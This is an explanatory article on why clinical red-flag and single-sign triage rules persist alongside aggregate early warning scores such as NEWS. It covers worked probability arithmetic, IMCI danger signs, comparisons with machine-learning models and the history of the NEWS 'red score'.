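# Why clinical red-flag and triage rules are written into care: teaching, audit and legal defence

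## What red-flag and triage rules are and where they are used

A red flag, or danger sign, is a clinical finding whose presence alone should prompt referral, investigation or urgent review. Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Very often the two are combined in a rule that tells staff to act immediately if a certain sign is present, even if everything else looks normal. For example, a health worker in a basic clinic sees a two-year-old who has a cough and cannot drink. The child takes 30 breaths a minute, well below the cut-off of 40 for fast breathing at that age, and makes no harsh noise on breathing in. The worker is using Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), the method of the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF for assessing sick children under five in such clinics. WHO's chart booklet, *Integrated Management of Childhood Illness* (2014),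 lists inability to drink or breastfeed as a "general danger sign", along with vomiting everything, convulsions, and lethargy or unconsciousness. A coughing child with any of these signs is classified in the booklet's pink box as having severe pneumonia or very severe disease. The worker therefore gives a first dose of antibiotic and refers the child urgently to hospital.

The worker still finishes the examination, quickly, because it may show what treatment the child needs before the journey, but no finding can cancel the referral.

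### One sign or a sum of points

Decision researchers call a rule of this type noncompensatory. *FFTrees*, a 2017 paper by Phillips, Neth and colleagues on building simple decision trees, defines the term to mean that once one finding has settled the decision, no other finding can outweigh it. Under a compensatory rule, a later finding can still outweigh an earlier one. The usual compensatory rule in a hospital is a score. Staff give points for each abnormal finding, add them up, and act when the total crosses a threshold. According to *Monitoring Vital Signs*, Morgan, Williams and Wright published the first early warning score in 1997, with up to three points for each of five measurements, including heart rate and breathing rate. The UK's current version is NEWS2, the 2017 revision of the National Early Warning Score.

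The two kinds of rule can be compared directly on hospital wards because both use the same vital signs. *Rapid response team members* lists the single-sign criteria of one large Australian teaching hospital. Staff there call a medical emergency team if a patient's breathing rate is above 30 or at most 7, oxygen saturation is below 89%, systolic blood pressure is below 90 or at least 200, or pulse is below 40 or at least 140. They also call the team if a patient is hard to rouse. Here are two invented patients, both breathing room air, with the NEWS2 points for each reading.

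| Reading | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 32 | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 0 | 93% | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 125 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Pulse | 84 | 0 | 118 | 2 |
| Temperature | 37.0°C | 0 | 38.5°C | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| **NEWS2 total** | | **3** | | **9** |
| **Single-sign limit crossed** | Yes (breathing) | | None | |

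Under the Australian criteria, patient A's breathing rate is enough to call the team. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) places patient A's total in its lowest band, 0 to 4, which calls for only a response from ward staff, although any single score of 3 has a separate trigger. Patient B has five mildly abnormal readings. None crosses an Australian limit, so those criteria don't require a call, but the readings total 9, well above the 7 at which the College calls for an urgent or emergency response from a team with critical care skills.

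Patient A's normal readings add zero to the total, so they do not cancel the points for fast breathing. But the total must reach 5 before the urgent response begins.

Noncompensatory rules can also classify a patient as low risk without weighing all her findings. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman whom a three-question tree for heart disease classifies as low risk at the second question, based on her type of chest pain. A regression model that also weighs her other findings puts her probability of heart disease at 70.7%. Red-flag rules are noncompensatory in one direction only. One sign is enough to escalate a patient's care, but a patient with no sign goes on to ordinary assessment. Here they are called single-sign triggers, meaning noncompensatory rules that fire when any one listed sign is present.

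### Misses and false alarms

Either kind of rule can miss a seriously ill patient or raise a false alarm by flagging someone who is not seriously ill. Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill patients whom the rule flags, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it does not flag.

The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British unit that appraised medical reviews, summarised work by Gao and colleagues (2007) on the warning systems that hospitals use on their wards. Across 15 hospital datasets with 20,197 patients, the median sensitivity was 43.3% and the median specificity 89.5%. A typical system therefore missed more than half of the patients who died, went to intensive care or otherwise met the definition of critical illness. Of the patients who set it off, a median of 36.7% were critically ill. Most of the datasets came from scores, so misses and false alarms are not limited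 to single-sign rules.

Triage usually has more than two outcomes, so its errors are called under-triage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are) and over-triage (rating a patient as more urgent than they are). *The power of simplicity* describes over-triage at a Michigan hospital where doctors, worried about lawsuits, sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about a quarter of them had a heart problem that warranted it. The unit became overcrowded and the quality of care declined.

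### Four families of rules

The danger signs used in child health are the clearest example. Nurses, clinical officers and community volunteers use them, often with no doctor nearby, and the action is almost always referral. The algorithm for Uganda's village health teams, *Classification, Referral and Treatment Algorithms*, tells volunteers to send a child to a health facility at once if any of five signs is present. One is chest indrawing, where the lower chest wall pulls inward as the child breathes in. WHO's *Integrated Management of Childhood Illness for High HIV Settings* (2008) also required urgent referral for chest indrawing, but by 2014 WHO's charts called for most such children to be sent home with oral amoxicillin. WHO's *Guideline on management of pneumonia and diarrhoea in children* (2024) reaffirmed the change for children with no danger sign. Some classifications on the IMCI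 charts require more than one sign. For example, a health worker classes dehydration as severe in a child with diarrhoea only if at least two of four signs are present, such as sunken eyes and a skin pinch that goes back very slowly.

On hospital wards, the users are mainly nurses, who take vital signs at intervals and call for help when a reading or a total score crosses a limit. The patient's care is then escalated to a more senior clinician, a specialist team or a higher level of care. At the Australian hospital above, the call brings an intensive care nurse, one or two resident doctors and two interns; a higher-grade call for the sickest patients adds an intensive care registrar and a second intensive care nurse. The Australian Capital Territory used a score, while New South Wales, which surrounds it, used single-sign triggers under the name Between the Flags. *Comparison of an early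 warning score to single triggering warning* tested which system gave earlier notice. Some systems combine the two approaches. One maternity system in *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* triggers a call for one markedly abnormal reading or two mildly abnormal ones.

Emergency departments sort everyone who arrives, typically into five levels that determine how long each patient may wait. In the Manchester Triage System, which many European hospitals use, a triage nurse works down a list of findings from most to least urgent, and the first one present sets the level. Disaster triage has to be cruder. In START (simple triage and rapid treatment), as *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* applied it to earthquake victims, anyone who can walk is "minor" and anyone who cannot breathe unaided counts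 as deceased. The rest are "immediate" if their breathing rate, blood pressure or ability to follow commands is unacceptable, and otherwise can wait. START was meant for mass casualties, but Polish ambulance crews use it on everyday calls, according to *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool*.

The fourth family is the lists of warning signs in guidelines for common complaints, which are what most doctors mean by "red flags". Back pain and headache are nearly always harmless, and the lists are meant to pick out the few cases that are not, such as back pain with numbness around the groin and loss of bladder control, or a headache that reaches full force within seconds. General practitioners, physiotherapists, pharmacists and telephone advice lines all use them. Depending on the sign, the patient goes for a scan, a blood test, a specialist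 appointment within days or straight to hospital. These lists are looser than the other three families. Many include items such as age or a past cancer, which describe the patient more than the illness, and clinicians have more freedom to discount them.

### When a rule becomes institutionalised

A family doctor may have a private rule of sending in any child who "looks wrong", but that rule is lost when the doctor retires. A rule is institutionalised when organisations have written it into guidelines, charts, training, inspection or payment, so that its use no longer depends on individual choice. IMCI shows how thoroughly this can be done. WHO published the generic chart in 1995. The danger-sign questions in its 2008 edition appear almost word for word in the 2014 edition and in the Bhutan Ministry of Health's *Integrated Management of Neonatal and Childhood Illness (IMNCI) Chart Booklet*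 (2025), the country's fourth edition since 2000. WHO's distance-learning course opens with a module on danger signs, and the Bhutanese booklet ends with forms on which staff record the assessment. The booklet also lists oxygen saturation below 90% in the urgent-referral box, whereas the 2014 chart mentioned it only in a footnote for clinics that own an oximeter.

Making a rule part of routine care can greatly change what health workers do. In poorer parts of sub-Saharan Africa, primary-level health workers referred fewer than 2% of children before Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI) was introduced and between 6% and 20% afterwards, according to earlier studies cited in *Child acute illness presentation and referrals at primary health clinics in Malawi*. Those studies differ in place and method, so IMCI may not explain the whole rise, and a higher referral rate does not show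 that the right children were referred.

### Easy to teach, easy to check, easy to defend

A common explanation for the spread of single-sign triggers is that organisations adopt them because staff learn them quickly, inspectors can check them, and they can be defended when someone complains or sues. This explanation has little to do with prediction. A rule can have one of these three properties without another.

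Teachability is how quickly and reliably staff can learn to apply a rule as written. Auditability is how easily a third party can tell from the record whether staff followed it. The instruction "call the team if you are worried about the patient" is easy to learn but hard to audit, because the notes don't show a worry that the nurse never wrote down. This may be part of why only one of the 23 ward scores mentioned in *Monitoring Vital Signs* included the nurse's concern. NEWS is harder to learn but easier to audit, because it leaves a row of numbers that anyone can add up again later to find errors in the total. Kolic and colleagues, whose study appears in the review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, found a wrong total for 18.9% of patients. Staff make mistakes with short lists too. In a Nigerian survey, *Knowledge of pulse oximetry, indications for oxygen therapy,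 and integrated management*, 371 of 463 health workers wrongly named fever as a general danger sign.

Defensibility is how well following a rule protects a clinician or institution if someone challenges the decision. The Michigan doctors believed that their habit of admitting patients when in doubt was highly defensible. It could hardly be audited, though, because the chart does not record how much doubt is enough. A cut-off that a single hospital invents for its own wards could be simple to teach and check but of little help in court if no outside guideline or expert supports it.

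### The puzzle

Single-sign triggers remain in use even though aggregate scores predict risk better, which suggests that prediction is not all that matters. The Royal College kept a single-sign trigger inside its own score, and Bhutan reissued the danger signs in 2025. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values*, concluded that the total separates high-risk from low-risk patients better than an extreme value in one vital sign does. Scores have since improved. The standard measure is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Over 362,926 hospital stays in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, an older score called MEWS reached 0.757, NEWS 0.829 and the machine-learning score eCART 0.895. A newer eCART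 also beat NEWS, by 0.834 to 0.766, in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*.

One reply is that simple rules lose less accuracy than people assume. Phillips and colleagues tested small decision trees on ten datasets and found that the trees predicted new cases about as well as regression and other complex methods. In a study included in the guideline update *Management of mass casualty incidents*, START predicted death among injured patients aged 16 to 64 with an area under the curve of 0.80. This reply is stronger for rules fitted to data or tested on it than for many danger-sign lists, because WHO usually reviewed the evidence and then had experts agree on the recommendations at a meeting. WHO's recommendations for assessing severe infection in newborns are an exception, because it simplified them based on the findings of a multi-centre study published in 2008.

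Another reply is that clinicians will not use tools they cannot follow. The Michigan hospital first tried to reduce its over-triage with a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator. These allocated patients better than the doctors had, but the doctors disliked using a tool they did not understand, and two researchers replaced it with a tree of three questions. Katsikopoulos, Pereira and Keller (2026), in *Fast-and-frugal decision trees for clinicians*, think such resistance can be well justified, because standard models are often opaque and still handle missing information poorly. This would explain why individual doctors prefer simple rules, but not why a ministry prints one on a chart or a college of physicians adds one to a score that already works without it.

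## How a single-sign rule decides and how many false alarms it gives

Each sign added to a list of danger signs helps staff catch more seriously ill patients, but also leads them to flag more people who are not. Basic probability shows how quickly both effects grow.

### Adding signs to a list

Under a single-sign trigger, staff miss a seriously ill patient only if that patient has none of the listed signs. Suppose the signs are independent: among seriously ill patients, having one sign makes the others neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among everyone else. The chance of a miss is then the product of the individual miss rates:

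combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − sensitivity of sign 1) × (1 − sensitivity of sign 2) × …

A patient who is not seriously ill avoids a false alarm only if every sign is absent, so the specificities multiply as well:

combined specificity = specificity of sign 1 × specificity of sign 2 × …

If a list has ten signs, each with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%, any one sign misses 70% of the seriously ill. But only 2.8% of them (0.7 to the tenth power) have none of the ten, so the list's sensitivity is about 97%. Its specificity is about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power).

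If staff apply the list to 10,000 patients, of whom 1% are seriously ill, they will flag 97 of the 100 ill patients and about 3,970 of the other 9,900. Seriously ill patients make up 2.4% of those flagged, which means about 41 false alarms for each ill patient found.

*Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* works through a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a disease that affects 1% of people. Of every 107 people who test positive, 8 have the disease. Doctors tend to guess much higher. The paper describes a 1982 study by Eddy in which doctors put the chance of disease after a positive test close to the test's sensitivity, even when the disease was very rare.

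### When signs occur together

Real signs are rarely independent. A child too drowsy to respond is probably also unable to drink, so the second sign mostly identifies children the first has already identified. Such overlap among ill patients lowers the list's sensitivity below 97%. Overlap among the other patients raises its specificity above 60%, because several false alarms fall on the same person. If all ten signs always appeared together, they would work as one sign, with 30% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

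A list performs worst when its signs tend to occur together in the same ill patients but separately in different patients who are not seriously ill. At the extreme, adding signs leaves sensitivity at 30% but lowers specificity to 60%. Only 0.7% of flagged patients are then seriously ill, so a flagged patient is less likely to be ill than one picked at random. A list performs much better when each sign points to a different dangerous illness, because ill patients then seldom share signs and each added sign finds new cases. A long list is therefore easier to justify for a clinic that sees every kind of sick child than for a single disease.

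People usually assume the signs are independent anyway, which saves a lot of work. Twenty yes-or-no signs can combine in more than a million ways, but according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, someone who treats them as independent needs to know only how well each sign predicts illness. Phillips and colleagues also give as a reason for the assumption that a method that looks for interactions between signs in a small dataset may pick up chance patterns and predict new cases less well. The assumption is reasonable for drafting a list, but someone has to test the whole list on patients to know how it performs.

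### How costly a miss has to be

Forty-one false alarms for each ill patient found may or may not be too many, depending on what the two errors cost. Let p be the probability that a patient is seriously ill, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The costs can include suffering and lost time as well as money. Referring the patient carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the referral is wasted if the patient is not ill. Not referring carries an expected cost of p × M. Referral is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

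p > F / (F + M)

If missing a case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, staff should refer anyone whose risk is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Doctors following Medical Algorithms' *protocol for evaluating patients with chest pain in the emergency department* admit a patient to coronary care when the probability of a heart attack is at least 7%. That threshold makes sense if missing a heart attack is about 13 times as bad as an unnecessary admission.

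Patients flagged by the ten-sign list have an average risk of 2.4%. Referring them all is worthwhile only if a miss does roughly 40 times as much harm as a false alarm. Below that ratio, referring none of them would be better. Many people would accept 40 to 1 for an illness that kills within days if the referral takes an afternoon.

However, a list can pass this test as a whole even if most of its signs fail it. The tenth sign changes the decision only for patients who have none of the first nine. That group includes about 4 of the 100 ill patients, and the tenth sign flags 1.2 of them. It also includes about 6,240 of the patients who are not ill, and the tenth sign flags 312 of them.

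| Signs on the list | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per ill patient found by the whole list | False alarms per extra ill patient found by the last sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 95% | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | 66% | 86% | 21 | 30 |
| 5 | 83% | 77% | 27 | 56 |
| 10 | 97% | 60% | 41 | 258 |

If a miss is 40 times as bad as a false alarm, the first three signs are worth including. The fourth is just short of worthwhile because it gives 41 false alarms per extra patient found, and the rest give far more. A committee that looks only at sensitivity will never notice this, because adding a sign cannot lower sensitivity.

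A single-sign rule ignores how many signs a patient has. By the same arithmetic, a patient with exactly one of the ten signs has a 0.4% chance of being seriously ill. This is below the 1% average because the nine absent signs lower the chance more than the one present sign raises it. With two signs the chance is 3%, and with three it is 20%. Referring only patients with at least two signs, which requires just a simple count, would cut false alarms by nearly four-fifths, from 3,970 to about 850. Specificity would rise from 60% to 91%, but sensitivity would fall from 97% to 85%.

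Some signs should trigger referral on their own. At a cost ratio of 40, a sign present in 30% of seriously ill patients would justify referral even if the other nine signs were absent, provided that fewer than about 0.8% of other patients had it. Such a sign is a red flag in the full sense, because normal findings on the rest of the list cannot bring the patient's risk below the threshold.

### Rules that ask questions in order

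A fast-and-frugal tree is a noncompensatory rule more elaborate than a list. It is a short series of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to each question, and both answers to the last, end the process with a decision. The Harding Center's *Simple Decision Trees (fast-and-frugal trees, FFT)* compares such trees to checklists in a fixed order. If "yes" always means "refer" and only the last "no" means "do not refer", the tree is a single-sign trigger. Reordering its questions changes how soon staff finish but not what they decide. Phillips and colleagues note that trees of this shape have high sensitivity and low specificity. Trees with both kinds of early exit tend to balance the two.

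The three-question tree for chest pain at the Michigan hospital is of the mixed kind. Its designers, Green and Mehr, began with the electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. According to *The power of simplicity*, the questions run as follows:

1. Does the tracing show a certain anomaly, called ST segment changes? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, the patient goes to a regular nursing bed.
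3. If it is, does the patient have any other risk factor, such as a past heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain? If so, the patient goes to coronary care, and otherwise to a regular bed.

A score can reproduce these decisions exactly. It gives 4 points for ST changes, 2 for chest pain as the main complaint and 1 for any other risk factor, and sends patients with at least 3 points to coronary care. ST changes alone are enough. Without them, a patient needs both of the other findings. An ordered rule and a weighted sum can give the same decisions when each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it, as here (4 > 2 + 1 and 2 > 1), because the later findings together can never outweigh an earlier one. A single-sign trigger can also be written as a score, with one point per sign and a cut-off of one. In NEWS, by contrast, no single reading earns enough points to reach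 the total for an urgent response.

The choice between a tree and a score depends on how much the signs differ in strength. Phillips and colleagues expect trees to do well when the weights fall steeply, for example 100, 50, 25 and so on down to 1, and badly when ten weak signs matter equally. The ten-sign list above is therefore close to the worst case for a simple rule. Such a rule would lose less accuracy with danger signs that differ widely in strength.

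Supporters of simple rules often cite the coronary tree. *The power of simplicity* reports that it produced fewer misses and a lower false-alarm rate than either the regression-based chart or the doctors, whose own decisions were slightly worse than chance. The trial behind this example, *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997), tested cards showing the chart's probabilities, which residents received and gave back in alternate weeks. The cards made no difference to admissions. The odds of a patient going to coronary care had already fallen by more than four-fifths after the residents heard the chart explained at a conference at least six months earlier. Just from learning about the chart, they matched its best sensitivity and specificity, whether or not they used it.

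The study covered 292 patients at one rural hospital, and the trial did not test the tree, so the study is weak evidence that the tree beats regression. It is more interesting as evidence that doctors can improve a great deal once someone tells them which few findings matter.

### Trees against regression and machine learning

In broader comparisons, the trees did well but did not come first. Phillips and colleagues compared methods on ten datasets using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which chance gives 50%. The trees averaged 83% on new cases, against 82% for logistic regression and 83% for random forests, which combine many larger trees. Support vector machines, another machine-learning method, crashed on two datasets but averaged 86% on the other eight, where the trees averaged 85%. The trees needed fewer than two findings per case. Balanced accuracy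 weights sensitivity and specificity equally, though, and Phillips and colleagues make no claim about tasks in which one matters more, such as referral for dangerous illness.

One result looks much better for the trees. In *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, Wegwarth, Balzer and colleagues (2026) used the records of 61,150 surgical patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin to predict delirium, or sudden confusion, after an operation. About 9% of the patients showed signs of it. Newly built trees reached a balanced accuracy of about 60%, compared with 50% to 52% for regression, random forests and two other methods.

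The comparison was lopsided, however, because evidently nobody had lowered the rival methods' cut-offs to suit an uncommon outcome. Those methods caught between 0% and 4% of cases and correctly left more than 99% of the other patients unflagged. Giesa, Haufe and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting postoperative delirium assessed by the Nursing Screening Delirium Scale*, had already studied almost the same patients with cut-offs chosen to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Using only information from before surgery, their boosted trees, which add up many small trees, had 62% sensitivity and 69% specificity, a balanced accuracy of about 65%. Plain logistic regression came within a point of that balanced accuracy. With data from the operation as well, a neural network reached 76% sensitivity and 65% specificity. These models used far more variables than the trees in the lopsided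 comparison, which could use at most five.

A model with few variables doesn't have to be a tree, either. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postoperative delirium in non-cardiac surgery* reports a five-variable machine-learning model from Samsung Medical Center, where 1.4% of 203,374 surgical patients had a diagnosis of delirium. Its best cut-off was a probability of 2%, which gave 76% sensitivity and 84% specificity.

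A simple rule, like a complex one, can perform poorly on data unlike the data it was built on. Wegwarth and colleagues also tested two older trees, built on carefully collected research data. On routine records these scored 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing. Some of the findings the trees needed were missing from the records, so the researchers had to reconstruct them from diagnosis and surgery codes. After they adjusted the cut-offs, the scores rose to 54% and 59%.

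Other work from 2025 and 2026 on interpretable rules in general finds trade-offs between simplicity and performance. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025), a method that produces readable rules averaged 76.9% accuracy on ten datasets, while two standard ways of building decision trees averaged 81.8% and 83.6%. The best rule-based method in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) reached 83.2%, still well below models that combine many trees. *Falling Trees* (2026) is closer to triage because it concerns rules that pick out high-risk cases after few questions. On one of its datasets, the new method matched a rival's overall loss and needed about 3 questions per positive case, compared with 4.5 for the rival. Despite the equal overall loss, it missed 22% of the positive cases while the rival missed 7%, and missed cases are the kind of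 error that triage is meant to prevent.

### Forty-four sets of criteria against NEWS

The most direct test of single-sign triggers comes from hospital wards. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria*, collected 44 published sets of single-sign calling criteria and applied them, along with NEWS, to 2,245,778 sets of vital signs. The readings came from 103,998 admissions to a hospital in Portsmouth, England, between 2011 and 2013. They then checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours of each set of readings. One of these events followed 0.9% of the sets.

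Each set of criteria has one sensitivity and one specificity. NEWS has a pair for every possible cut-off, and these pairs form a curve. All 44 sets fell below the NEWS curve for the combined outcome and for each of the three outcomes separately. The table compares each of three sets with a nearby NEWS cut-off. The last two columns convert the published percentages into alarms per 10,000 sets of readings.

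| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, restricted criteria | 32.7% | 97.4% | 30 | 260 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 44.5% | 97.4% | 41 | 260 |
| Holder criteria | 50.8% | 93.8% | 47 | 610 |
| NEWS of 6 or more | 56.0% | 95.2% | 52 | 480 |
| Harrison, early criteria | 71.2% | 71.5% | 66 | 2,820 |
| NEWS of 4 or more | 76.1% | 85.1% | 70 | 1,480 |

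Some single-sign sets caught more cases than NEWS did at its emergency threshold of 7. The Holder criteria caught 47 cases to NEWS's 41, but gave more than twice as many false alarms. Lowering the NEWS cut-off to 6 would have caught more cases than the Holder criteria, with fewer calls. Smith and colleagues think a score does better because many diseases disturb several vital signs slightly before they push any one to an extreme.

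The study has weaknesses that favour NEWS. Its data came from the hospital where researchers had developed the score's immediate predecessor, and prediction tools usually work best where they were developed. Several authors had helped to develop or validate NEWS, or worked for a hospital trust that earned royalties from the software used to record the readings. The researchers left out "staff are worried about the patient", which prompts many emergency calls, reasoning that worried staff can override NEWS too. They also omitted seizures and a threatened airway, though these accounted for under 3% of calls in a ten-year record. Still, the gap is wide and consistent, and it barely changed when the researchers reran the analysis with one randomly chosen set of readings per admission.

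### What accuracy leaves unexplained

On the Portsmouth figures, all 44 single-sign sets lie below the NEWS curve, so however much worse a miss is than a false alarm, some NEWS cut-off results in less total harm from errors than any of the sets. Defenders of single-sign triggers often say that a cautious rule is worth its false alarms because a miss is so much worse. That argument can justify a low threshold, with a great many false alarms, but not choosing one of these sets over NEWS. A hospital that wants above all to avoid misses can set its NEWS cut-off at 3, which caught 85% of cases, more than any of the single-sign sets did.

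Accuracy also doesn't explain why the sets differ so much. They flagged between 1.5% and 28.5% of the readings that were not followed by a bad outcome. If the designers were all weighing misses against false alarms, they must have disagreed widely about how much each matters.

Speed is a more promising explanation. *Rational decision making in medicine* puts a typical consultation at about 11 minutes, with less than 2 available for looking anything up. A tree can reduce the number of questions and tests. Phillips and colleagues calculate that their heart-disease tree would cost about $123 per patient, against roughly $300 for all the available tests. But a single-sign trigger saves little on patients who are not seriously ill, and they make up most of the work. Staff can stop at the first sign they find, but they have to check the entire list to clear a patient. With the ten signs above,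 patients who are not seriously ill need about eight questions on average. The trigger saves even less on a ward, where nurses take all the vital signs anyway.

A single-sign trigger could still be more accurate in practice, because staff don't have to add up a score. Smith and colleagues had a computer apply every rule without mistakes, and they warn that people on a ward may not get the same results. Kolic and colleagues found that nurses often add up NEWS wrongly. How much of the gap in accuracy closes when staff avoid these errors depends on how well they apply each kind of rule after ordinary training.

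## How a single-sign trigger entered the UK early warning score

NEWS is a compensatory score, but it has also contained a single-sign trigger since 2012. Its designers added the trigger to an earlier score that didn't have one. Researchers soon found that the trigger created a lot of work for a small gain in detection, but the Royal College of Physicians kept it.

### How the points add up

Each of the six NEWS readings scores 0 in the normal range and up to 3 as it moves away from normal. Systolic pressure, for example, scores 0 from 111 to 219, 1 from 101 to 110, 2 from 91 to 100, and 3 at 90 or below or at 220 or above. Patients on extra oxygen get another 2 points, so the highest possible total is 20.

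A hypothetical patient recovering from a hernia operation has a systolic pressure of 88, which scores 3. He is alert and breathing room air at 16 breaths a minute, with a saturation of 97%, a pulse of 78 and a temperature of 36.8°C, all of which score 0. His total is 3, in the lowest band. On the total alone, a nurse would assess him and could wait four to six hours before taking the next readings. But under the 2012 rules, any single reading worth 3 points was a "red score", shown in red on the chart, and required the same response as a total of 5 or 6. A doctor or a specialist nurse would have had to review him urgently, and ward staff would have had to repeat his readings at least every hour.

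He may be well, because some people naturally have a systolic pressure below 100. He may also be bleeding internally while a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, keeps his pulse from rising. His total is the same in both cases, but the red score means that someone checks which it is.

A second invented patient has a pulse of 115 and a temperature of 39.2°C, each worth 2 points. Her total of 4 is higher than the man's, but she has no red score, so the nurse decides whether to call a doctor. A patient who has several moderately abnormal readings and needs oxygen can reach 12 points without a red score.

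### What the committee decided in 2012

In 2007 a Royal College of Physicians task force found that hospitals across the National Health Service (NHS) were using many different early warning scores. Hospitals often altered published scores, so a nurse who moved to another ward might have to learn new cut-offs. The College set up a committee, chaired by the physician Bryan Williams, to write a single score for everyone, and published its report, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, in 2012. Williams wrote in the preface that finding the best system was only part of the task, and stressed the "huge advantages" of everybody using the same one.

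According to the report, staff in different hospitals would have a common language for how ill a patient was. One colour-coded chart would replace the many then in use, and staff could take one training course and use what they learned anywhere. The charts would also give hospitals comparable records for audit and for planning staff numbers.

These are reasons to have one system, whatever its rules. They apply equally to NEWS without the red score, a version that would be slightly easier to teach.

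The red score came instead from the committee's own discussion. The committee started from ViEWS, a score developed in Portsmouth, whose designers meant only its total to guide decisions. After making small changes to the points, the committee discussed what staff should do if one reading was extreme but the total was low. Its members agreed that an extreme value "could not be ignored" and needed urgent evaluation by itself. The report attributes this decision to the group's clinical opinion, "linked to patient safety and clinical governance". Clinical governance is the NHS term for how a hospital answers for the quality of its care. That reason seems closer to defensibility than to prediction, because a hospital would find it hard to explain to a family why a nurse had recorded a breathing rate of 6 in the red part of the chart and called nobody.

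The committee considered the burden of alerts more carefully when it chose the cut-off for the total score. Using readings from Portsmouth, it calculated that a cut-off of 4 would raise an alert for 28% of readings on an acute medical unit and a cut-off of 5 for about 20%, and it chose 5. Its evaluation includes no such calculation for the red score.

The committee's examples of extreme values were a heart rate below 40, a breathing rate below 8 and a temperature below 35°C, which few doctors would want to ignore. A breathing rate of 25 or an oxygen saturation of 91% also triggers the red score, though both are much less alarming.

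### 970 calls for each extra patient

Jarvis and colleagues later assessed the burden of requiring staff to call for help on a red score alone. They used 942,887 complete sets of readings from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth in 2010 and 2011, and checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours of each set. At that time the hospital required a call only at a total of 6 or more, not for a red score alone, so the records largely show what happens to patients with a red score without the trigger.

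About 15% of the sets had a total of 3 or 4, and a quarter of these included a red score. To stop patients with long stays or frequent readings from dominating the results, the researchers picked one set at random from each stay, calculated the risks, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the odds of any of the three outcomes, relative to the odds at a total of 5.

| Total | Red score? | Urgent review under the 2012 rules? | Relative odds of a bad outcome |
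|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | With or without | Yes | 1.00 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 0.54 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.41 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| 3 | No | No | 0.20 |

The total mattered much more than the red score. The odds roughly doubled with each extra point. Among patients with the same total, those with a red score had slightly higher odds, but the difference could have been due to chance. The man with low blood pressure has relative odds of 0.25 and the woman with the fast pulse and fever has 0.41, though the difference between their groups could also be due to chance. The 2012 rules guaranteed an urgent review only for the man.

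Jarvis and colleagues then applied the rules to all the readings to see how many calls staff would have made and how many patients with a bad outcome would have had at least one call in the 24 hours before it.

| Rule | Calls per day | Patients detected per day | Share of bad outcomes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 | 93.6% |
| Total of 5 or more, or any red score | 307 | 3.08 | 96.3% |

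The red score added 87 calls and 0.09 detected patients a day, which is about 970 extra calls for each extra patient. Because the published figures are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 860 to 1,100. Under the total alone, staff made about 74 calls for each patient detected. (The paper averages over 488 days, although its dates span only about 398. This affects the daily figures but not the ratios.)

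If each review takes 20 minutes, 970 of them take about 320 hours, or eight weeks of a doctor's full-time work. Some people would accept that workload for a good chance of preventing a death. Jarvis and colleagues were more concerned about the other work it would take staff away from. Extra calls take doctors away from sicker patients and can lead everyone to take alarms less seriously, while hourly readings disturb patients' sleep and keep nurses from other work.

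The same figures can also be used to defend the red score. The total alone missed 6.4% of patients with a bad outcome. Adding the red score reduced this to 3.7%, catching about two in five of the patients the total missed. The count also leaves out any benefit from earlier detection. If a red score would have brought a doctor 20 hours before a cardiac arrest and the total only 2 hours before, both rules count as having detected the patient. However, the study could not show whether an earlier call would have changed the outcome.

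Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The study covers one hospital and has no information on treatment. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and one very abnormal reading may have worried them more than several mild ones. A problem in a single organ is also easier to recognise and treat. Patients with a red score may therefore have done well partly because staff had already helped them, which would make the trigger look less useful than it is. But treatment would have had to prevent about three-quarters of the bad outcomes among patients with a red score and a total of 3 to hide a risk as high as that of patients with a total of 5.

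Several of the researchers had designed ViEWS, so they were testing an addition to their own score. One of them, Gary Smith, had also sat on the committee that made that addition.

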